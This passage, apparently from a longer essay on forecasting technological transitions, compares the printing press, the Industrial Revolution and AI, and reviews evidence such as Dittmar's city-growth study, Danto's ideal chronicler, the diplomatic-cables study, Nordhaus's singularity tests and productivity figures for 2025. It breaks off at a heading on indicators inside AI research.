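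Dewar forecast that networks could change society as profoundly as printing had, that their unintended consequences would dominate the intended ones, and that the full effects would take decades to see. He advised governments to regulate the Internet as little as possible and to experiment with policy.

### How the forecasts turned out

He also gave deliberately cautious figures for 2010. He started from estimates, already out of date in 1998, that 28% of American households had a computer and 11% had a network connection, and he projected that these would rise to 50% and 30%. The actual figures in 2010 were about 75% and 70%. His figures for computing power were too high. He expected a general-purpose computer to perform at least a trillion operations a second, but the main processor of an ordinary 2010 laptop managed tens of billions. He extrapolated all these figures from recent technology,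 not from the history of printing.

The forecast about unintended consequences looks right, but it could hardly have failed. Dewar himself wrote that every successful technology has them, and he didn't say which ones would dominate this time. One example is that the web now supplies training text for language models, which nobody built it to do. He came closest to specifics in his "afterthoughts", which listed spam, viruses, automated propaganda, people who post to start fights, and people who publish someone's address so that strangers will harass them. These problems later became central to arguments about the Internet. He found them by looking at the network of his own day, and he noted that historians had barely studied the corresponding abuses of print.

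The forecast that the effects would take decades to see is harder to score. Some commercial winners emerged quickly, such as Google, which was founded in the year of the paper and dominated web search within a few years. People still disagree about the effects on politics, as he expected, but the forecast has no deadline, so it can stay open indefinitely. His colleague Carl Builder had used the same precedent to make a riskier forecast, that information technology could bring down the power of the nation-state as printing had helped bring down the power of the Catholic Church. So far it hasn't, and some states now control what their citizens can access online.

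Dewar also wrote flatly that copyright would not work on networked computers. File sharing badly hurt the music industry, but licensed streaming later won back many paying listeners, and copyright law still applies online.

His advice against regulation rests on the claim that countries fell behind if they restricted printing. The Islamic empires fit this claim, since on his account they suppressed the press until the nineteenth century. China and Korea, which had movable type before Europe, fit much less well, because he attributes their slow uptake to causes other than regulation. For China he cites its thousands of characters and watery inks, and for Korea, scholars who kept using Chinese characters after the country had an alphabet. More recently, China has censored its Internet heavily and still built some of the world's largest Internet companies. A later chapter by Dewar and Ang, *The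 cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, makes the more modest claim that the history of printing is useful for thinking about policy under serious uncertainty.

### The same precedent, applied to AI

In 2023, The Wall Street Journal published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They wrote that AI was about to shake up human thought more than anything since printing. They also argued that AI reverses what printing did, because printing spread human thought widely, while a language model condenses a vast amount of it into a few paragraphs. Enlightenment scientists built knowledge in steps that others could test, but nobody can trace how a model reaches its answer, so people may come to know more without understanding more. They also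 expected a few companies and states to control the most powerful systems, because the largest models cost over $1 billion to train.

Nearly all of this comes from the differences between AI and printing, which they saw by examining AI. They use printing mainly to show how large they think the change will be. One difference that worried them, that AI gave answers without citations, has also turned out to be temporary. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's views of technology, it returned one real title with the wrong date and invented the rest. Many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources, although the sources don't always support the answer.

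New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) disputes the historical claim in its title and calls printing a bad analogy for AI. The blog post responds to an interview in which the biographer Walter Isaacson raised the comparison while talking with Schmidt. The Enlightenment began more than two centuries after Gutenberg, which leaves plenty of time for other causes. Printing may have been necessary for the Enlightenment but not sufficient.

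Kissinger and his co-authors concluded from the printing press that society urgently needed new moral and strategic leadership. Jeff Jarvis, an American writer on journalism, draws nearly the opposite lesson about urgency. His 2023 book *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* treats the age of print as an exceptional period that is now ending, and stresses how long people took to work out what print was for. The essay, the newspaper and the modern novel all appeared between about 1580 and 1605, some 130 to 155 years after Gutenberg's press. Jarvis was writing mainly about the Internet, but the same delay after ChatGPT's release would put the comparable inventions between about 2150 and 2180. A government that took this timetable literally would have little reason to hurry.

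In 2025, Farrell and colleagues grouped large models with print but declined to infer from the comparison how much the models would matter. The history of print supports their caution, because print's effects depended on how people used it.

In *We are an information revolution species* (2023), University of Chicago historian Ada Palmer describes an information revolution that has lasted twenty generations, which makes it harder to treat printing as a single event. Gutenberg's bulky Bibles came first, pocket-sized books followed forty years later, and networks of news riders and pamphleteers came twenty years after that. In 1517 Luther's theses reached London in print 17 days after he released them in Wittenberg. Someone who had seen only the Bibles would have had little basis for predicting the Reformation, and it isn't clear which of these stages a chatbot corresponds to.

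### What early presses did for cities

Economists had long found no evidence that printing raised national income or productivity. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar looked at cities instead. Of the 1,811 European cities in his data, 205 had a press by 1500. City incomes aren't available for the period, so he used population growth as a measure of prosperity. More people died in cities than were born there, so a city could grow only if it attracted migrants.

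He compared cities with and without early presses, adjusting for size, location, universities and political institutions. The two groups grew at similar rates between 1400 and 1500, but between 1500 and 1600 the cities with presses grew about 20 percentage points more.

But printers might have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway. To address this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. Durable type was cast from an alloy of lead, tin and antimony. The recipe was a trade secret, and nobody is known to have published full instructions until 1540. Printers who had learned the craft in Mainz carried it outwards, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early, regardless of their growth prospects. Cities closer to Mainz had no significant growth advantage before printing, but they did afterwards. When Dittmar estimated the effect of a press using only the variation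 in adoption linked to distance from Mainz, it rose to 78 percentage points. Using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead gave no significant effect.

The evidence that presses helped is much stronger than the evidence on how much they helped. The standard error of the larger estimate implies a 95% range from about 1 to more than 200 percentage points.

The benefit was also very uneven. In the sample of 202 cities with complete records, ports with an early press ended the sixteenth century about four times as large, relative to their starting size, as comparable ports without one. In other cities the advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant. Only 16 ports in this sample had early presses, so the fourfold figure is rough. Dittmar's explanation is that printers sold merchants what they needed for long-distance trade, such as arithmetic textbooks,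 bookkeeping guides and interest tables, and merchants with cheap water transport could profit most from them.

National figures could miss all this for several reasons. Printing was a tiny industry, and its wider benefits stayed close to the press because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Shipping and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Only about one city in nine had an early press, and most Europeans lived in the countryside, so national averages dilute the effect. Presses also spread the religious ideas behind wars that devastated parts of Germany and the Netherlands, and those wars may have cancelled some of the economic gain.

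Cities with presses may have grown by attracting people who would otherwise have moved to other cities, in which case the country as a whole gained little. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of city growth in the sixteenth century, but this assumes that presses didn't slow growth elsewhere, an assumption for which he offers evidence.

His findings show that a technology can have large local effects that national statistics miss. Economists likewise could not find productivity gains from computers until the mid-1990s. A lack of national gains in AI's first years would therefore be weak evidence that AI is unimportant, but it would not be evidence that hidden gains exist. The faster growth of ports also doesn't show that printing caused the Reformation or modern science.

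Later research has focused on how many printers competed in a city rather than whether it had a press. According to an article from LSE, many cities had only one printing firm, and competition was fundamental to how printing changed the spread of ideas. If the same is true of AI, the number of competing developers may matter as well as the number of users.

### Did print change thought, or did people make print reliable?

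Dewar relied on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's 1979 book *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* for the claim that printing changed thought. She argued that scribes added new mistakes each time they copied a manuscript, so scholars trusted the oldest texts most. A printer could produce hundreds of identical copies, which she called "typographical fixity", so readers in different places could compare the same page and send corrections for the next edition. Texts improved over time instead of getting worse, and scholars began to see knowledge as something that accumulates. Botanists knew about 600 kinds of plant in the Middle Ages and had catalogued 6,000 by 1623. Printing also let Copernicus compare Ptolemy with other authorities and find where they disagreed.

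Eisenstein accepted that change has many causes and that the first century of print produced a culture much like the one scribes had produced. Even so, her claims about the Renaissance and science were controversial among historians.

The historian Adrian Johns gave the best-known reply in *The Nature of the Book*, published the same year as Dewar's paper, arguing that fixity was not a property of the press. Early printers pirated each other's books, changed texts without permission and made many mistakes. The printers of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 corrected pages during the print run and bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together, so copies differ. To decide whether to believe a book, readers had to find out who had printed it. In Johns's account, people made print trustworthy over generations, through booksellers' registers, rules against piracy, and institutions such as the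 Royal Society that vouched for what they published.

The two positions are partly compatible, since a press does make similar copies much easier to produce, but they lead to different forecasts. If the effects of printing came mainly from the machine's properties, a forecaster should study what AI can do and expect similar effects wherever it spreads. If Johns is right, the forecaster should ask who checks what AI produces, who answers for its mistakes and how soon people can agree on the rules. The same system could then have very different effects in two countries, and its technical abilities would be of little use in predicting when those effects would arrive.

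The evidence on how printing spread fits Johns's account better. Movable type did not transform China or Korea as it did Europe, and within Europe early presses helped ports far more than other cities. Neither fact shows what printing did to people's thinking, but both suggest that the technology needed suitable conditions to have large effects.

The dispute also weakens the contrast that Kissinger and his co-authors drew between reliable Enlightenment science and unreliable AI. They compared a medium that people had spent centuries learning to check with one that was a few months old. Readers in 1600 also had trouble judging which books to trust. But a suspicious reader could at least find out who had printed a book and ask how the author knew, while a model's developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

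### How fast presses and chatbots spread

Printing spread quickly for its time. VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change* quotes Werner Rolewinck, who in 1474 credited its rapid spread with opening up a treasury of knowledge. Still, after fifty years only 11% of the cities in Dittmar's data had a press, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities had none. Even a printer who knew the trade needed a full set of equipment, which cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years.

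ChatGPT gained more than a million users within days of its release in November 2022. In October 2025, just under three years after the release, OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users, close to a tenth of the world's population. If we compare reaching a tenth of the world's people with reaching a tenth of Europe's cities, ChatGPT spread about 17 times as fast as the printing press.

That comparison is mismatched, because a press is a means of production and a chatbot user is more like a reader. The nearest equivalent of a press is a company that can train a leading model, and few companies can. ChatGPT also reached people through phones and networks they already had, whereas printers had to carry their equipment from town to town and often find someone to finance the business.

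Nobody has shown that institutions now change 17 times as fast as they did after the printing press. Users can adopt a chatbot in minutes, but schools, courts and professions still take years to change their rules, and on Johns's account those slower changes determined what printing became. Historians needed about a century of printing before the outlines of its effects became clear. Dividing that by 17 gives six years, which would bring AI's full effects into view around 2028, but this assumes that everything speeds up by the same factor.

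### Do analogies improve forecasts?

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether people forecast better when they use analogies in a structured way. They asked experts to predict what the parties had decided in eight conflicts. Some experts used only their own judgment. Others listed similar past situations, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the conflict. An administrator, rather than the experts, then turned these answers into a forecast.

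| Method | Forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 32%, little better than chance |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Letting the experts work together did not help. The main result supports using analogies in a disciplined way, but it doesn't show that using analogies is better than using none, because the unaided experts may well have had some in mind. The 60% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because experts with several analogies and relevant experience may have known more about conflicts and might have done better with any method.

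INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* gives a reason to discount experts' confidence in their unaided forecasts. It reports that 28% of 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, the gap could be chance, but most of the high-confidence forecasts were still wrong.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about printing and AI. The researchers could score every answer because each conflict had a short list of possible outcomes and they knew which had occurred. A forecast about AI's effect on society has no such list and may take a century to resolve. An expert can compare many strikes, wars and negotiations, but there was only one European printing revolution, and nobody alive has direct experience of it. A forecaster who relies on printing alone therefore meets neither of the conditions under which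 accuracy reached 60%.

Forecasters could still borrow the procedure and write down several precedents before choosing one. Dewar mentioned two more in a footnote. Anyone could buy a radio transmitter in the mid-1920s, and many people bought citizens' band radios in the 1970s. Both technologies let many people talk to many others, as networked computers do, but they never reached critical mass because the airwaves had limited room and governments regulated them. Listing both cases beside printing would have made profound change look less certain.

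## Why transitions are recognised late

People may see the importance of a major change only generations later, as they did with printing. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that some delay is unavoidable, however well informed the observer. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows and records everything as it happens, even in other people's minds. In 1618 the chronicler could record that rebels in Prague had thrown royal officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could know how long the war would last. Nor could the chronicler record the importance of Isaac Newton's birth when it happened, because that depended on his later work.

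An event is historic because of what follows from it, so someone recording it as it happens can't know that it is historic. The same is true of a transition in intelligence, because a change counts as one only if it lasts. Someone watching an early cell swallow a bacterium without digesting it could not have known that all animals and plants would descend from the pair.

Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, distinguishes two reasons why an event's importance may become clear only later. One is that the future isn't settled yet, as in Prague. The other is that observers lack the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and noticed none of the marks that a glacier had left all around them. They needed the idea that glaciers had shaped such valleys, not any further event, since the glacier had melted long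 before.

Philosophers disagree about how much Danto proved. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, argues that Danto confused an event's properties with its relations to other events, and that nothing important follows from the thought experiment. Northcott accepts Danto's point but thinks it has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that unsettled questions have to wait. For forecasting, the main limitation is that Danto ruled out only certainty, so good guesses are still possible. Someone in 1618 could reasonably have thought a long war likely. How often such guesses are right is a question for experiment.

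### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested Danto's claim on 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department exchanged with its embassies and consulates between 1973 and 1979. Many dealt with routine business such as travel schedules. Decades later, historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers used this selection as their measure of historical importance and tried to predict it from the cables alone.

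Their first predictor used the markings that diplomats put on each cable to show how secret it was and who needed to read it. "Cherokee", for example, marked cables for the president or the secretary of state. The researchers gave 22 such markings positive or negative weights and scored each cable by adding up its weights.

The second predictor was a machine-learning model that stood in for the ideal chronicler. It used thousands of features, including the text of the cables, which the researchers summarised as a mixture of 500 topics. They trained the model on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and the historians' choices, then tested it on the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which historians had selected 168.

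| Results on the 1979 cables | Diplomats' markings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (flagged and later selected) | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms (flagged but not selected) | 753 | 173 |
| Misses (selected but not flagged) | 151 | 141 |
| Share of flagged cables that were hits | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Share of selected cables found | 10% | 16% |

Both predictors did far better than chance. A cable drawn at random from 1979 had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being selected, compared with 1 in 45 if the diplomats' markings flagged it and 1 in 7 if the model did. The two predictors found mostly different cables, but even together they found only 41 of the 168 that were selected.

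Much of the difficulty comes from how rare historic cables are. Suppose a test recognises 90% of historic cables and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary ones. Given 168 of each, it would correctly flag 151 historic cables and wrongly flag about two ordinary ones. Given all the cables from 1979, it would flag the same 151 historic cables and about 3,200 ordinary ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. Risi and colleagues found the same effect when they added ordinary cables to their sample. They used a score that combines the last two rows of the table and equals 1 for a perfect predictor. The score for the diplomats' markings fell from 0.86, with one ordinary cable for each selected one, to 0.05 with all the cables.

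The model also had trouble with subjects it had rarely seen. Among the cables that historians selected, one of the lowest-scoring came from a review of the State Department's rule against hiring gay people. It looked like routine administration, and no other selected cable dealt with the subject. The later history of gay rights made its importance clear. Transitions should be especially hard for such a model to recognise, because they let people do things that nobody could do before, so past examples offer little guidance.

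The results may understate how well contemporaries recognised important events. Eight of the ten cables that scored highest on the diplomats' markings concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution and the civil war in El Salvador, so the diplomats often knew which events mattered. Historians may have chosen one cable to represent many on the same subject. If we also count as correct the 83 false alarms that were on the same subjects as the model's hits, 55% of its flags were right. Diplomats who marked a cable secret also weren't forecasting what historians would think. The sociologist Emily Erikson says in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) that the selection of cables rested on the subjective judgment of a few historians.

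Cables are also poor evidence about changes that take centuries, because they usually report on recent business. Nobody could have sent a cable announcing that farming or industry had begun. The evidence would be spread over thousands of routine reports on harvests, prices and trade, none of them historic by itself. But a slow change gives people many more chances to notice it than a single event does, and the industrial revolution is a test of how well they use those chances.

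### What the classical economists expected

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo wrote their main works between 1776 and 1817, while cotton mills and steam engines were spreading through Britain. In an article for VoxEU, the historical demographer Anthony Wrigley observes that all three dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth, and had an excellent reason to. Wrigley (2003) explained in a British Academy lecture that almost everything people made came from plants or animals, so the productivity of the land limited output. A growing population would have to farm poorer soil, each extra worker would add less, and profits would fall until investment stopped. Ricardo called this end point the "stationary state". According to the HET Website, he thought it was inevitable, though trade and technical progress might postpone it.

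Wrigley argues that the economists' forecast also matched what had happened in earlier periods of industrial advance, according to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of his work. Anyone who used those periods as a reference class would have agreed with Ricardo. This outside view failed because the new case differed from the old ones in something the economists had treated as fixed.

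Steam engines burned coal from underground, so people needed less land to produce energy. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that 1% more land would have raised English output by 0.54% before the industrial revolution, but by only 0.29% by 1860. On these estimates, the land limit Ricardo relied on was already weakening when he wrote.

The Open University describes a public fascination in the 1780s with the new cotton mills, their machines and the steep rise in cotton exports. Smith and others had recorded an earlier growth of manufacturing. But the three economists did not expect growth to continue for generations.

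The Industrial Revolution had been under way for decades before it was named. *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution* traces the idea of a British "industrial revolution" to France in the 1820s, where writers compared it with their own political revolution. The economist Adolphe Blanqui used the phrase in 1837, Friedrich Engels in 1845 and John Stuart Mill in 1848. Engels wrote in German, and his book did not appear in English until 1887. The historian Arnold Toynbee popularised the phrase in English with lectures published in 1884, about a century after the cotton boom.

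### A starting date that moved by two centuries

Historians traditionally dated the start of modern growth to around 1800. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of how fast Britain grew during the industrial revolution, which moved the start of growth earlier. For example, if output per person was 100 in 1830, growth of 1% a year implies that it was 61 in 1780, while growth of 0.5% implies that it was already 78, so more of the growth must have happened before 1780. Other historians, including Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, have replied that this revision understates how fast and how deeply society changed.

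Bouscasse and colleagues looked for the start of productivity growth in England, using wages and population from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest model is

W = (1 − α) A (Z/L)^α

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how strongly wages fall as more people share the land. The Black Death provided a way to estimate α, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. The change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s gave 0.70. With that value, doubling the population at constant productivity cuts wages by 38%. If the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62%.

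England's wages and population were almost the same in 1630 as in 1300, so its productivity had hardly changed. Over the following decades, wages and population began to rise together, which can happen in this model only if productivity is growing. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of that growth to 1600.

The 1600 date is uncertain. The simple model gives a 59% probability that growth began before 1640 and 73% that it began before 1680, although the fuller models favour 1600 more strongly. The researchers allowed only dates between 1550 and 1800, and they chose 1810 for a second increase in growth before running the model. Their results also don't rule out very slow growth before 1600, such as the roughly 0.4% per decade that Michael Kremer's population figures imply between 1200 and 1500.

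As the researchers revised the paper, the date of 1600 stayed the same but the estimated size of the change shifted. The table compares the 2021 version, slides from November 2022, a draft from March 2023 and the published article. The period in its last column starts between 1760 and 1810, depending on the version.

| Version | Productivity growth per decade from 1600 | Growth per decade in the industrial revolution |
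|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4% | 18% |
| November 2022 | 3% | 4% |
| March 2023 | 3% | 6% |
| Published article (2025) | 2% | 5% |
| Published article, if the importance of land stays constant | 3% | 16% |

In 2021, the researchers concluded that the industrial revolution had been revolutionary, siding with the traditional view against Crafts and Harley. In 2025, they attributed much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land instead of to productivity. Their estimate of the rise in productivity between 1500 and 1850 fell from more than fivefold to just under twofold. Most of this difference comes from how the model treats land, as the last two rows show. The switch to coal happened either way, but whether it counts as productivity growth depends on how detailed the model is.

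Other measures give different dates. One series of output per person shows slow growth in Britain from 1270, while city growth suggests that western Europe began to diverge from the rest of the world in about 1500. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because productivity, incomes and cities need not start growing at the same time.

The choice of start date can reverse a forecast based on intervals. If printing began in 1450, industry in 1780 and the computer in 1945, the gaps are 330 and 165 years. The second gap is half the first, and if the next one halves again, the next transition falls in about 2027. Moving the start of industry to 1600 makes the gaps lengthen, from 150 to 345 years, and the same method then puts the next transition after 2700.

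### Noticing, grasping the size, and agreeing on the date

These disputes involve three separate delays, and better data would shorten some more than others.

People sometimes notice a change quickly. They discussed the cotton boom while it was happening, and Werner Rolewinck praised the spread of printing within about twenty years of Gutenberg's Bible. But slow growth is hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. In the simple model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity after 1600 grew by about 4% per decade, and temporary swings were typically as large. Even with perfect figures, which nobody in the seventeenth century had, about one decade in four would have shown a decline, and the upward trend would have taken roughly forty years to stand out clearly. Even with modern data, anyone watching only the total population would have noticed the slowdown in world population growth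 about twenty years late. A much faster change should stand out sooner, and choosing measurements in advance may help.

People took longer to grasp the size of the change brought by industry. Four decades after Smith's book, Ricardo still expected growth to end, and most English speakers had no common name for the change until the 1880s. Both of the reasons Northcott describes applied to Ricardo. More data would have helped him only a little, because the size of the change depended on railways, steamships and factories that nobody had built yet. He also had no example of an economy that had escaped the limits of its land.

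Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, nearly 250 years after Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. New records could narrow the range of dates, but historians would still have to agree on whether "the start" means the first rise in productivity, the first factories or the first lasting rise in wages. People living through a transition don't need an exact date, but a forecaster who calculates from the gaps between transitions does.

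### Events that people called historic at once

People seem to have recognised some events without these delays. Risi and colleagues say that people immediately hailed the moon landing, the fall of the Berlin Wall, the discovery of DNA's double helix and Einstein's special relativity as historic, and still regard them that way. They also note that within days of the storming of the Bastille in 1789, people saw it as a legitimate act of popular revolution.

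The moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall were sudden and public, and people already had a standard for judging them. The American government had announced the moon landing as a goal eight years earlier, and Germans had lived with a divided Berlin for decades. Einstein's theory and the double helix fit this pattern less well, but scientists could still compare each discovery with existing questions. The industrial revolution, by contrast, had no agreed goal and did not happen on a single day. Even the significance of the storming of the Bastille was only partly clear at the time, because people took years to see how the French Revolution would change ideas about who had the right to rule.

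These examples also benefit from hindsight, because it is easy to remember the events that were called historic and stayed important, and to forget the others. In a simple web search, Risi and colleagues found the phrase "historic moment" used more than 100 times a month. Matthew Connelly, the historian on their team, blames "a kind of narcissism of the present". Derricourt uses "presentism" for the same habit among people who list major changes.

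People can therefore announce too many transitions and still be late to recognise the real ones. As with Hanson's forecast, experts' past failure to foresee a transition is little reason to believe any particular new claim.

### How long a forecast can stay unscored

Suppose someone in 1750 had predicted that lasting economic growth would begin in Britain within fifty years. Someone judging the forecast by wages in 1800 would probably have called it wrong, because Bouscasse and colleagues find that English real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, while the population grew rapidly. Ricardo in 1817 might have accepted that the economy was growing but denied that it would last. Toynbee in the 1880s would have called the forecast right. A reader of their 2025 article could object that productivity growth had begun 150 years before the forecast.

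Late recognition also makes forecasts of the next transition hard to check. Even if one occurs on the predicted date, people may need decades to see that the change has lasted and how large it is. Historians could later move its start outside the predicted period. A forecast can also look right at first and prove wrong later if growth stops, as it did in the earlier booms that the classical economists knew about. Because of this delay, a forecaster can always defend a bad forecast by saying that it is too early to judge.

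Von Foerster's population equation was easier to score because it gave a number of people for every year. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that historians who guess what unopened archives contain should write down specific claims in advance, with a level of confidence for each. This is partly to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that we guessed correctly all along. Someone forecasting a transition could likewise name a growth rate, a date and the data that will show whether the forecast was right. Modis named dates in advance but would decide himself what counted as a milestone.

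If someone predicts that world output will grow by 10% in a particular year, economists can check the figure soon after the year ends, but they will have to wait longer to learn whether the growth was part of a transition or a boom.

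## Tests for whether a transition is under way now

Setting tests in advance can shorten part of this delay, because people then know what to measure. The economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; final journal version 2021). By "singularity" he means an economy that grows by more than 20% a year, not the date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite.

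### How cheap computing could speed up the whole economy

Nordhaus's January 2017 revision starts from the cost of computing, which fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. How much this raises economic growth depends on whether information can replace the labour, energy and materials that production also needs.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labour with computers as computers get cheaper. If computers become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using more than 1% more computers per worker, the elasticity is above 1, and computers take a growing share of total spending. If the increase is less than 1%, the elasticity is below 1, and computers take a shrinking share even as they improve.

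The growth rate of output in Nordhaus's model is

α(g_A + g_K) + (1 − α)g_L

where g_A is the rate at which capital improves, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of capital and labour, and α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a perfectly competitive economy, α equals capital's share of national income.

If the elasticity is 1, α stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is below 1, α falls towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is above 1, α rises towards 1. Some of the extra output is then invested in more capital, the capital improves every year, and growth keeps speeding up. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Workers' share of income almost vanished, but by year 80 their wages were growing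 by 200% a year.

Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The tests therefore look for machines replacing workers across the economy rather than AI that speeds up AI research.

### Six tests on American data

| Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and the data can't show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
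| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It did, although the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive |
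| Unmeasured gains from computing raise productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus extrapolated the trends in the two positive tests and concluded that the singularity "is not near". In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the share keeps rising at its recent pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

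*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, summarises this as "not before 2100", which is more certain than the evidence supports. The date assumes that about 15 years of steady change will continue at the same rate, but the theory being tested predicts acceleration. The two positive results are also weak. Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise in capital's share.

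### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues this work with monthly updates. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests, those on productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. It drops two others because reliable, current figures are hard to get. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, because that ratio might rise at first, if machines multiply before they raise output much, but would fall later as each machine produced more. Nordhaus's negative result on that test was therefore not clear evidence against a singularity.

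The lab added other measures, for a total of 12. It fits a trend to each one, usually from 1997 to 2019, and simulates how the measure would have varied if the trend had stopped in 2010. A measure counts as mild evidence if its latest one-year average is above 80% of the simulations, and as strong evidence if it is above 95%.

| Evidence on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
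| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". With these cut-offs, chance alone would put two or three of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong rows. Six are there, but several of those measure nearly the same thing. Because the baseline is 2010, a trend that began earlier can also count as new evidence. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trend, so recent AI may have contributed little to them.

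Another edition of the lab's tracker lists interest rates as neutral instead of mild, although the lab's comment on them is the same. Because small changes can move an indicator across a cut-off, which indicators moved is more informative than how many are positive. So far, the positive indicators mostly concern investment and who receives the income, while output and productivity show no break. This could be the start of a transition or an investment boom that no transition follows.

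### How long faster growth takes to show

Growth statistics are slow to reveal a modest change because growth varies so much from year to year. Suppose yearly growth typically varies by two percentage points around its average, and the average suddenly rises by *d* points. After *n* years, the standard error of the new average is 2/√n. The rise stands two standard errors clear of the old average when

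n = (4/d)²

| Rise in average growth | Years until it stands two standard errors clear |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 |
| 1 point | 16 |
| 2 points | 4 |
| 4 points | 1 |
| 10 points | Visible in the first year, at five times the usual variation |

This calculation assumes that we know the old average exactly, that the rise is sudden and permanent, that we know when it began, and that one year's growth doesn't affect the next. Relaxing these assumptions usually makes the wait longer. If we estimated the old average from 50 years of data, detecting the one-point rise would take about 24 years, and with 20 years of data it would take 80. If half of each year's deviation carried over into the next, the wait would grow from 16 years to 48. Even under the original assumptions, the observed average has only a 50% chance of being at least two standard errors above the old one after 16 years, and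 reaching an 80% chance takes about 32 years.

Forecasters can therefore test a prediction of 20% growth quickly, but testing a prediction of one extra percentage point may take longer than their lifetimes. The calculation also rules out only chance as an explanation for faster growth. A recovery from a war or pandemic could raise growth by ten points for a year too.

### American productivity in 2025

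The first disagreements over AI's economic effects involve small changes of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated American productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He thought earlier investment in AI was starting to pay off, but said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

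In an article republished by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, The Economist estimated that productivity grew about 1.9% in 2025, just below its long-run average of about 2%. Brynjolfsson's figures imply that growth rose by 1.3 points, while The Economist's imply that it fell slightly. They disagree about both how much productivity grew in 2025 and which past period to compare it with, and better data can settle only the first question.

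Even if Brynjolfsson's figure is right, a rise of 1.3 points would take more than nine years to distinguish from normal variation in the example above. If productivity growth varied by only one point a year, it would take a little over two years. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, a fund manager's commentary, reports growth of 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, which would extend the run of faster growth but still leave it too short to pass the test.

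Even a lasting rise in productivity could have causes other than new technology. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, output grew at about the same pace through 2025 as in 2013–2019, while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Firms might have used new technology to save labour. They might also have cut extra hours they had carried since the last downturn, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Spending on data centres could also have raised output per hour, because it adds to output while employing few people.

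### Indicators inside AI research

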